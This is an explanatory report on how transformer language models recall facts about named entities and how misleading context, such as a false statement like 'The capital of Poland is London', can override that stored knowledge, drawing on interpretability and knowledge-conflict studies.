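# When Context Overrides What a Language Model Has Stored About an Entity

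## How a transformer recalls a fact about a named entity

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. By training on a very large amount of text, it learns many facts about named people, places and companies. Given the words "The Colosseum is in the country of", even a small open model will continue with "Italy" without looking anything up. A fact of this kind has a *subject* (the Colosseum), a *relation* (which country it is in) and an *attribute* (Italy). A model's *stored knowledge* about a subject is the information it can produce from its trained weights alone, without added context.

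Real prompts usually contain added context, such as a paragraph about Madrid or a list of Spanish monuments before the question. Either can make "Spain" a likelier next word, even without a claim that the Colosseum is in Spain. Such a *contextual cue* sometimes makes a model fail a question that it answers correctly without the cue, a failure called *override*. To understand override, we first need to know how recall works when nothing interferes. Most of what is known about this comes from open models of up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These are far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

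### From words to scores

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 48.

Each layer holds two kinds of component. An *attention head* reads information at some token positions and writes it to another, so a head working at the final "of" can fetch something from "Colosseum". How much it takes from each position depends on weights that it computes afresh for every prompt, and researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with high weights. An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position and moves nothing sideways. Many researchers think that much of a model's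 factual knowledge sits in the MLP layers. Neither component overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total at each position is the *residual stream*. Addition is the most useful feature of the architecture for studying recall, because researchers can separate the sum into its terms.

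After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2) a score, called a *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit changes nothing. Adding one to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

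In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "Country" comes after "Colosseum", so the network processes the name without any information about which question will follow. The network makes its prediction at the last position, "of", so anything it has computed about the Colosseum at the name must reach "of" through an attention head.

### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the order of events during recall, which most later research takes as its starting point. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly.

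Recall begins with *subject enrichment*. In the early and middle layers, the vector at the last token of the name accumulates information associated with the subject, whether or not the prompt will need it. The researchers showed this by applying the model's own final scoring step to the vector at intermediate layers and looking at the top tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's vector gave "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award", among others. They then compared the top 50 tokens with words from Wikipedia passages about the same subject. In the upper layers, close to half of the tokens matched. The match rate was much lower for the raw vectors of the name's own tokens, the best of which averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL.

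MLP layers do most of this filling-up. When Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the last token of the name, the share of matching tokens in GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Methods that edit a fact by changing a model's weights grew out of closely related findings.

Next, information about the relation reaches the final position, followed by information about the subject. The researchers found this order with a technique they named attention knockout, which stops the final position from attending to chosen words across a band of layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Blocking the words outside the name, which mostly express the relation, cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the name cut it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred in later layers. So when information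 about the Colosseum reaches the final position, "of", that position already holds something like "name a country".

The information that attention brings from the name to the final position is often the answer itself. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output at that position. Geva and colleagues call this *attribute extraction*. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's enriched vector, so the attention heads pick it out rather than merely carry it across. The researchers found the link from subject to attribute in the weights of a single head for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Extraction also depends on the enrichment. When the researchers fed the heads an early, unenriched version of the name's vector, the extraction rate dropped by up to half.

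The account has limitations. Applying the final scoring step to a vector from an intermediate layer is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. A knockout also cannot undo the transfer of information between positions before the blocked band of layers. A bigger limitation for this report is that the account covers only short sentences containing just the subject and the relation, and only those that the model got right.

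### Two ways of looking inside

Researchers in this field rely mainly on two methods. The first, *direct logit attribution*, uses the fact that each attention head adds its output to the residual stream. The step from the final vector to the logits is linear apart from a rescaling, so researchers can apply this step to a single head's output and measure how much that head adds to the logit for "Italy" or "Spain".

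*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) goes further and splits each head's points by the position they came from, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, one head in layer 23 adds 1.257 points to "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt. About 0.960 of that comes from the name and 0.304 from the words for the relation (the two don't sum exactly to the total because of the rescaling).

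*Activation patching* tests whether an internal value causes a model to give a particular answer. The experimenter runs two prompts, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) starts with a prompt about the capital of France and replaces its final-position vector at a middle layer with the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan. If the copied vector already contained the finished answer, the output would be "Japanese". In four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the output was mostly "French". At the most favourable layer for each model, the model applied the copied relation to the original country in 79 to 86% of cases and gave the copied prompt's answer in at most 11%. At that depth, the vector therefore specifies that the answer is a language but not which country it belongs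 to.

Each method can give misleading results. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *InversionView* that direct logit attribution suits only components that affect the model's output directly. A component can appear to contribute nothing when a later component uses its output. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found such a case in GPT-2 small, described in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. Read on its own, the output of one late MLP layer gave almost no probability to either the country or its capital. But the capital first moved ahead of the country when that output was added to the residual stream.

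Deleting a component to measure how much it matters has a different problem, since later parts of the network tend to compensate for the missing component. Chughtai and colleagues therefore cut only the direct path from the component to the logits.

*Circuit Tracing* introduced a newer approach, which replaces the MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret and draws a graph of the steps the model takes on one prompt. The evidence about recall under a misleading context still comes mainly from the two older methods.

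### Recall as a sum

Chughtai and colleagues found that recall is less precise than the simple lookup the three-step account suggests. They used 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations and did most of their analysis on Pythia-2.8b. For each prompt, they tracked the right answer and two groups of wrong ones. The first group contained other attributes of the subject, such as "Rome" or "ruins" for the Colosseum. The second contained answers that would fit the relation for a different subject, such as "Egypt" or "Greece".

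Both countries and words associated with the Colosseum appear near the top of the model's output. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second, "Rome" third, "Egypt" fourteenth, "Greece" sixteenth and "ancient" thirty-fourth. The high scores for "Albania", which has no Colosseum, and "Rome", which is not a country, would make sense if the model adds contributions from separate sources. One source would raise the scores of countries and another the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, with only "Italy" receiving both contributions.

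Chughtai and colleagues sorted attention heads by which tokens they draw on to raise the right answer's score. For each relation, they averaged each head's contribution from the subject's tokens and its contribution from the relation's tokens over all the prompts. A head is a *subject head* if the subject's contribution is more than 10 times the relation's, a *relation head* if the relation's is more than 10 times the subject's, and a *mixed head* otherwise. They acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the boundary of the mixed group is fuzzy.

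Subject heads extract attributes from the enriched name largely regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly raises the score of "basketball", which the researchers call a misfire. One head in layer 22 seems to extract basketball and no other sport, and it attends strongly to Jordan's name whatever the question is. The researchers found only a handful of heads that adjust to the question. One that handles countries, for example, attends more to the name when the answer should be a country or a city.

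Relation heads, by contrast, attend to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of countries in general, almost regardless of which landmark the sentence is about. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the strongest of them ranked "territory", "countries", "England" and "Netherlands" above "France". When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top relation heads between prompts about different athletes, average performance did not drop, as one would expect if those outputs contain nothing about the particular athlete.

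Mixed heads, such as the layer 23 head with 0.960 and 0.304, attend to both places and collect points from each. The fourth contributor is the MLP layers at the final position, which raise many answers of the right type together without favouring the correct one.

Across the whole dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the correct answer's logit (measured against the average token), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, so no single source dominates. These shares leave out a few components that lower the correct answer's logit. Cutting the direct path of any one group worsens the model's predictions. For the country prompts, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) by 250%, and removing the relation heads' contribution raised it by 710%.

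Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern *additive*, meaning that several components each add to the right answer, their outputs differ in kind, and the right answer scores highest in the sum even where it would not in a single component's output. Their toy example is a test for divisibility by 6. A number gets one point if it is even and one point if it is divisible by 3, minus 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither condition alone is enough to identify them.

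They guess that a network settles on this scheme because a few shallow routes are easier for it than one long chain of steps, and because softmax limits the effect of stray points. Once "Italy" is several points ahead, a few stray points for "Rome" hardly change the output.

The scheme changes with model size. In Pythia-6.9b, a larger model of the same family, one head attends only to the relation's words, yet it raises the scores of "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The researchers suspected that facts about the athlete had passed into the words "plays the sport of" at an earlier layer. When they blocked attention from those words back to the name, the head promoted the same sports for everyone. They expect larger models to have even more elaborate circuits, which is a reason not to assume that the four-part division applies unchanged to a frontier model.

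### What a cue does to the sum

An additive scheme does not record where each point came from, which is a weakness. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Source of the points | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: "The Colosseum" | 4 | 0.5 |
| Relation: "is in the country of" | 2 | 2 |
| **Total without a cue** | 6 | 2.5 |
| Cue elsewhere in the prompt | 0 | 4 |
| **Total with the cue** | 6 | 6.5 |

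If "Italy" and "Spain" are the only candidates, the probability of "Italy" without the cue is e^6 / (e^6 + e^2.5), or about 0.97. If a paragraph about Madrid placed before the question adds 4 points to "Spain", the probability of "Italy" falls to e^6 / (e^6 + e^6.5), or about 0.38, and the model outputs "Spain". Nothing stored about the Colosseum has changed, and the subject still adds 4 points to "Italy".

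The effect of a cue is far from proportional to its size. A cue worth 2 points would leave "Italy" at 0.82, and most users would never notice the change. At 3.5 points the two countries tie. The effect depends on the lead that the stored fact provides, which differs between subjects. Suppose an obscure Roman amphitheatre adds only 1 point to "Italy" instead of 4. Without a cue, the model still answers correctly with a probability of 0.62, but a 1-point cue lowers that to 0.38.

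The table is simplified. In a real model, a cue can also lower the right answer's own logit. Text before the name can also change the name's enriched vector, since later positions attend to earlier ones, so the vector for the Colosseum may differ after a paragraph about Madrid. One has to measure each override to tell whether the context outweighs the stored fact or weakens its retrieval.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

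Later work has supported this order of events. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention knockouts on English and non-English prompts and found nearly the same pattern in both, with subject and relation information moving to the final position in layers 10 to 20.

Agarwal confirms this order more fully by measuring the gap between when the relation takes control of the output and when the subject does. He patched the final position at every second layer in two versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2, and recorded where a relation from another prompt, and then a subject from another prompt, began to control the output. The relation took control 10 to 16 layers before the subject, a gap of 31 to 44% of the model's depth. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation took control at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20.

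The fact is available at the name's position many layers before it determines the answer, so the delay does not mean that the model is slow to find it. When Agarwal patched the name's position in the early and middle layers, the answer switched in 90 to 100% of cases, while patching the final position in those same layers did almost nothing. This may leave room for context to override the fact, because for many layers the final position is set to produce a country but not yet a particular one. However, the prompts were short fill-in-the-blank sentences, so nobody has used this method to show that a contextual cue changes the answer during those layers.

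The early account of where facts are stored does not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. In the GPT family and most of the LLaMA models, the early MLP layers at the end of the name mattered most, as before. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also mattered, often more than the MLP layers.

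Choe and colleagues' evidence is mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention after scrambling the name did a lot to recover the right answer, yet severing the most important attention layer reduced the effect by only 8%, against 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. They suggest that information bypassed the blocked attention layer, and attention's importance reappeared when they zeroed its output across five layers. That explanation seems plausible. It is still safer to conclude that attention and MLPs both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model, than that model families split cleanly between them, particularly because LLaMA-3.2-3B also relied on attention in the five-layer test.

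Even within one model, a contiguous band of enrichment layers seems to be an average over many different paths. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports a search in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of computations on an entity's vector that still yields the right answer. These minimal paths were often sparse, skipping layers, and they differed between facts.

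Researchers also disagree about the last step. According to Geva and colleagues, attention heads bring the attribute to the final position. Lv and colleagues, who studied models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B, describe something closer to a function call, in which certain heads carry the *name* of the country to the final position and a late MLP layer then turns "France" into "Paris".

The two accounts partly overlap. One of the heads that carry the country's name in GPT-2 small also produces some capitals by itself, and Geva and colleagues found that MLP layers produced the answer in 31.3% of their prompts. The difference between the accounts would still matter for override. If late layers convert whatever name has reached the final position, a cue could override the stored fact by delivering the wrong name, even though the conversion itself works correctly. Lv and colleagues also report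 that the final layer suppresses confident answers. Undoing this in GPT-2 small raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 25.9%, so a low output probability is not good evidence of a weakly stored fact.

The additive idea has become part of the standard summary. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, present it as a refinement of the three-step account, and one of their experiments fits it. They trained simple classifiers on the attention heads' outputs to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed. The classifiers were right 91% of the time with the full outputs from LLaMA-3.1-8B, but 65% of the time with only the part of each output that came from the first entity's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore comes from somewhere other than the name.

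Recent theoretical work describes at least two ways a transformer can recall facts. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a one-layer attention-only model with a relation head and a subject head. The relation head puts forward every attribute of the right type, and the subject head filters out those that do not belong to the subject. This proves only that such a division of labour can work. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) finds a different mechanism in small trained networks. There, the subject's starting vector already contains its attributes, blended together, and the MLP layer merely selects among them according to the relation. Given suitable new subject vectors, the same MLP handled entirely new facts without retraining, so "the facts are in the MLP layers" should not be treated as a general rule.

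### Override, gap filling and reasonable use of context

If a model is given text about Spain and then wrongly places a monument in Spain, that error alone does not show that the context overrode a stored fact. The model may never have stored the monument's location.

Context can override a fact only if the model had already stored it. The test is to ask the question without the cue, more than once and in more than one wording, and get the right answer, then add the cue, leave the question unchanged, and get a different answer. Any extra paragraph may change a model's output a little, so a third version with neutral text of about the same length helps show whether this particular paragraph shifted the answer towards Spain.

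In *gap filling*, the model has stored nothing specific about the subject and answers from association. The subject's row in the sum is nearly flat, but the relation's row is not, so some country will still score highest. Chughtai and colleagues give a small example of a flat subject row. Heads that extract a sport from an athlete's name extracted none from Stephen Hawking's. If a prompt asked for his sport, the relation heads would still raise the scores of football and tennis, and a small contribution from anything else in the text could then decide the answer.

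A model's failure to give a fact without a cue does not show that the cue filled a gap, because the model may have stored the fact but been unable to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. It counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable attempts when given the original article text up to the point where the answer appears. It counted a fact as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject given the attribute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly.

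Before anyone concludes that a model lacks a fact, the model should be tested with help, such as source text or room to reason. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) offers a third kind of help. It supplies the first token of the right answer and checks whether the model can finish it, using the first tokens of equally likely wrong answers as a control. If the model fails with all three kinds of help, gap filling is the reasonable conclusion. If it succeeds, the case is neither gap filling nor override in the strict sense, because the stored fact was not determining the answer even before the cue was added.

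A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. For example, it might place an amphitheatre in Italy only because the name sounds Italian. Testing the model on an invented name that sounds similar is useful but not conclusive, because a stored fact and an association with the sound can both produce the same answer.

Sometimes a model is right to change its answer because of context. Michael Jordan is also the name of a well-known statistician, so if the prompt has been discussing machine learning at Berkeley, "basketball" would be a mistake. Changing an answer is a *reasonable use of context* when the added text changes which answer is correct. A paragraph about Madrid doesn't change the correct location of the Colosseum, unless it comes from a novel that places the Colosseum somewhere else.

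Context can also help a model recall what it has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that listing related facts before a question improves recall, even with the model's reasoning switched off. The additive picture would lead us to expect this, since nearby words can add points to the right answer as easily as to a wrong one.

A flat assertion such as "The Colosseum is in Spain" is harder to interpret than any of these. It addresses the question the model is about to answer, and nothing in the sentence shows whether its writer is mistaken, joking or setting up a story.

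## A false statement in the prompt: "The capital of Poland is London"

A *conflicting statement* gives a different answer to the question the model is then asked. Most research on misleading context uses statements like this, often about capital cities, because nearly every country has one well-known capital. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced the design that later studies copied. Each of their prompts opens with a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the country's capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, plus a few alternative names, to make 62,992 prompts. For the Poland prompt, they counted an output as *memorised* if it contained Warsaw and as *in-context* if it contained London. Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised answer to 43% of the prompts and the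 in-context answer to 26%.

The experiment measures whether the prompt or the model's stored knowledge determines the output. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is ambiguous about which capital the user wants, so the 26% is not an error rate.

How often the names occur in training data affects which answer the model gives. Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. The more common the country, the more often the model gave the memorised capital. This fits the additive picture, in which a well-learned fact starts with a bigger lead. It is less obvious why the models adopted a common city such as Beijing less readily than a rare one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Perhaps Beijing's strong tie to China makes the models less likely to give it as another country's capital, though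 the experiment does not test that.

Larger models also gave more memorised answers, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. As model size grew, this increase appeared first for common countries and then for rarer ones.

### What held in 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* with 47,299 prompts about capitals on 31 open models, the largest being Qwen3-32B. They also tested five other relations, including athletes' sports, books' authors and companies' founders.

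Larger models again gave more memorised answers. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.53, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. But some of this correlation arises because larger models know more. Fouilhé and colleagues measured this by asking for the same facts without the false statement. Across the six relations, Pythia's recall rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. On book authors, GPT-2 and every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0%. If one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it seems to be filling a gap in its knowledge, so a memorised share near zero doesn't show whether the prompt can override what a model has stored.

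Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of them. The correlation with size was only 0.48 and 0.43 for these two relations, compared with roughly 0.8 for the other four. Missing knowledge in the small models therefore probably explains a good part of the size effect in those four.

A score of 0% doesn't prove that nothing is stored. Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the probability of the right answer with that of one random wrong answer. In every relation, every model gave the right answer the higher probability at least half the time. Guessing would also give half, so this is weak evidence that the smallest models had stored the authors.

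The frequency effect held in 17 of the 31 models. A model counted if the correlation between a country's frequency and its memorised answers was at least 0.3, and the gap between the most common and rarest tenths of countries was at least 5 percentage points. In Pythia-12B, the memorised share rose from 10.9% in the rarest tenth to 74.5% in the most common. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the share did not rise.

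Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a frequency effect in Qwen3. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, and may have stored even rare capitals firmly. Or the problem may be their measure of frequency, which came from general web, news and encyclopedia text because Qwen3's training data is not public. An effect would also be hard to detect in Qwen3-14B, which gave the memorised answer to at most 2.4% of the prompts in any group of countries. But this can't fully explain the result, because the base version of the same model gave the memorised answer to 21 to 32% and showed no frequency effect either.

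Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length, had no consistent effect. Averaged over the six relations, it lowered the memorised share by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. On book authors, it lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct. These figures may not describe the models as people use them, because all the models received plain text without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally get, and could produce only ten tokens, too few for a reasoning model to reason.

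### Question wording and filler text

The wording of the question had a larger effect than most of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and tried five ways of asking. With the original question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital on 0.0% of the prompts. With "The capital of Poland is" it did so on 71.0%, and with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" on 95.0%. The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, which seems to come from a test on the Pythia models alone. The main text and appendix give 95.0, which matches the Qwen3-14B results. For GPT-2 models, the rate changed by only 7 to 16 points.

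The frequency effect was missing in a test that used only the question-and-answer format, in which Qwen3-14B almost never gives the memorised answer. The effect might well reappear with a different question.

Irrelevant text can matter almost as much. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells, with no mention of a country or capital, between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of in-context answers rose from 29% to 93%. The position of the extra text mattered too. When they moved the false statement to the end of the passage, directly before the question, the share was only 41%, whereas a model that copied the most recent assertion would show the opposite pattern.

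The result did not carry over to other model families. The same passage raised in-context answers by 16.4 points in the base version of Qwen3-4B, but lowered them by 28.2 points in the post-trained version and by 38.8 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim had a much more consistent effect, raising in-context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Repetition also worked, at least in Pythia, where stating the falsehood twice raised in-context answers to between 85 and 97% at every model size. Part of the effect may come merely from the word "London" appearing in the prompt, which is known as contextual entrainment. Pythia-160M favoured London just as strongly after a sentence stating that the capital is *not* London.

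### Persuasion and susceptibility

A count of memorised answers misses any change too small to flip the output. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the model's whole probability distribution. The *persuasion score* belongs to a context c placed before a question q about a particular entity:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

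The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after this context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The score is zero if the context leaves the distribution at that average. The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question and its entity, and averages persuasion over the contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

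susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Suppose there are two equally common contexts, one naming London as the capital of Poland and the other naming Lima. After either one, the model gives Warsaw a probability of 0.8 and the named city 0.2. London's average probability across the two contexts is 0.1, so the context naming London doubles that probability, and its persuasion score is 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14. For a country the model has stored little about, the named city might get 0.9 each time, with the same other city getting the remaining 0.1. The persuasion score would then be 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62. In each case, both contexts have the same persuasion score, so the susceptibility score equals it.

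Neither score shows whether the answer got worse. A true sentence that makes the model surer of Warsaw also counts as persuasive.

Du and colleagues computed susceptibility scores for 122 relations in six Pythia models, using real and invented entities. In Pythia-6.9b, familiar entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. This is close to comparing override with gap filling, because a model cannot have stored anything about an invented country. The more relevant test compares susceptibility with how often an entity and its answer occur near each other in the training text. The correlation was −0.23, which is real but weak. Susceptibility varied widely among rare facts but was seldom high for very common ones.

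The content of the context mattered more consistently. With open questions, contexts that named the entity in the question were significantly more persuasive than contexts about other entities for 95 to 100% of relations, depending on the model. Adding "Definitely" made contexts more persuasive mainly with yes-or-no questions.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that influence which answer the model gives. They used direct logit attribution to measure how much each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads favoured Warsaw over London, then tested promising heads by multiplying their output by a constant. A head that favours the stored answer is a *memory head*, and one that favours the prompt's answer is an *in-context head*, or *context head* in later papers.

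Multiplying the output of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 made it push against the stored answer instead of towards it. This raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the stored answer was much harder, and increasing the same head's output brought memorised answers only to 50%.

The head also seems to deal with geography more than with memory in general. The tokens it promotes most strongly are mostly geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to a dataset of facts from many fields, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer in-context answers and more invalid ones.

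*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports a more basic problem with these labels. The paper introduced ParaConflict, the set of six relations that Fouilhé and colleagues later used. It tests each fact without a conflict, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph of invented support for the falsehood. Gemma, a small open model from Google, gave the true answer in 78.1% of cases without a conflict, 11.3% after the false sentence and 0.2% after the paragraph.

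They then took the four heads in Gemma whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single false sentence. By that test, all four supported the stored fact. After the coherent paragraph, however, removing two of them lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. A head's role therefore depends on what the earlier layers pass to it, and switching off heads chosen on one kind of prompt can do harm on another.

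Removing more heads does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues ranked the heads whose individual removal made the stored answer more likely after a coherent paragraph. Removing the top head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

A two-layer toy network, with one head per layer, shows how this can happen. The first head marks each word with the word before it. The second head can use those marks to copy the answer stated in the prompt, but it can also attend to the subject and produce the stored fact. The stored fact wins if

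e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃

where C₂ and C₁ set how strongly the second head attends to the subject and to the stated answer, and C₄ and C₃ set how strongly it turns each of them into an output. When copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. Yet removing the first one disables the copying, after which the second recalls the fact. Anyone who removes both has deleted the fact along with the interference.

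Li and colleagues' method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid this problem. It uses four examples to find a few heads for which scaling, either up or down, does not hurt the desired answer on average under any type of conflict. JuICE runs the model once unaltered and saves those heads' outputs. It then runs the model again and adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so the correction does not depend on how changes earlier in the model affect the heads. Gemma's accuracy after a coherent paragraph rose from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for a one-run version. Its accuracy without a conflict stayed at about 79%. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that JuICE also works with a small subset of heads when the conflict lies within the model's own stored knowledge. Someone still has to decide whether to favor the prompt's answer or the stored one, since JuICE can strengthen either.

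A direction in one layer's vector may be a steadier place to intervene than individual heads. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 on prompts that explicitly told them to follow or ignore the context. In each model they found a single direction in one layer's vector that encoded this choice. Shifting the vector along that direction changed whether the model answered from the context or from what it had stored, even in versions without this training. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, since many heads with shifting roles could feed the same signal.

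None of this settles whether the false statement outweighs the stored fact or stops the model from retrieving it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence that it interferes with retrieval in open models that accept both text and images. They tested each model only on facts it could recall without a conflict. When they blocked attention from the entity's name to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they also fixed the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the unblocked run. So attention to the false statement normally weakens the enrichment of the name that recall depends on.

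These models take more layers to identify a building from a photograph than from its name. After a false statement about a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored country in 2% of cases when the question named the building and in 83% when it showed a picture. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to the suppression arriving too late. The gap varied a lot between models, and the larger Gemma-3-27B barely showed one.

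### When certainty protects a fact

A false statement in the prompt can sometimes override even a well-known fact. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the evidence on this looks contradictory because researchers have mixed three situations. In the first, the model sees only a conflicting statement, and the quality of that statement decides the outcome. In the second, the model has already given its own answer, and its certainty about the fact becomes important. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

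Jeripity Venkata tested this on five models, three of them commercial, with 450 questions from PopQA, which covers facts such as who directed a film. The study used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how well a model would know each fact. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the false statement.

| Model | Statement alone: obscure / famous | After the model's own answer: obscure / famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
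|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the prompt contained only the false statement, Llama was the only model that clearly kept famous facts more often than less famous ones. When the model had already answered, every model did so except Gemini, where the difference was tiny. Even then, Claude and GPT-5.5 abandoned famous facts about 70% of the time.

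It is less certain that answering first caused the difference. The follow-up message in that test also announced that a new source disagreed, which might by itself make a model less likely to accept the new claim. When Jeripity Venkata instead included the models' earlier answers within a single message, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini stayed above 90% for both obscure and famous facts. Given how much a phrase like "Of course" affected Qwen3, the announcement needs a separate test.

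The models also could not answer many of the questions even without a false statement. Claude got 52% right and DeepSeek 39.6%, so the results for the obscure group include both cases where the false statement overrode a stored answer and cases where it filled a gap. In the single-message test, Llama followed the false statement on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference between the two.

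Instructions had by far the largest effect in the three commercial models. On a sample of 100 questions, all five models followed the statement every time when told to rely only on the document. When told that the document might contain errors and to use their own knowledge, the commercial models followed it 6 to 12% of the time.

### When the prompt should win

A user who asks what a document claims, or who is writing a novel in which London is the capital of Poland, wants the model to use the answer in the prompt. So does a user who knows of a change that came after the model's training. For example, Ciudad de la Paz is now the capital of Equatorial Guinea by decree (Radio Macuto, *Ciudad de la Paz, capital de papel y funcionarios en Bata*, 2026). A model trained on older text would answer Malabo, and a prompt that names the new capital should change that answer.

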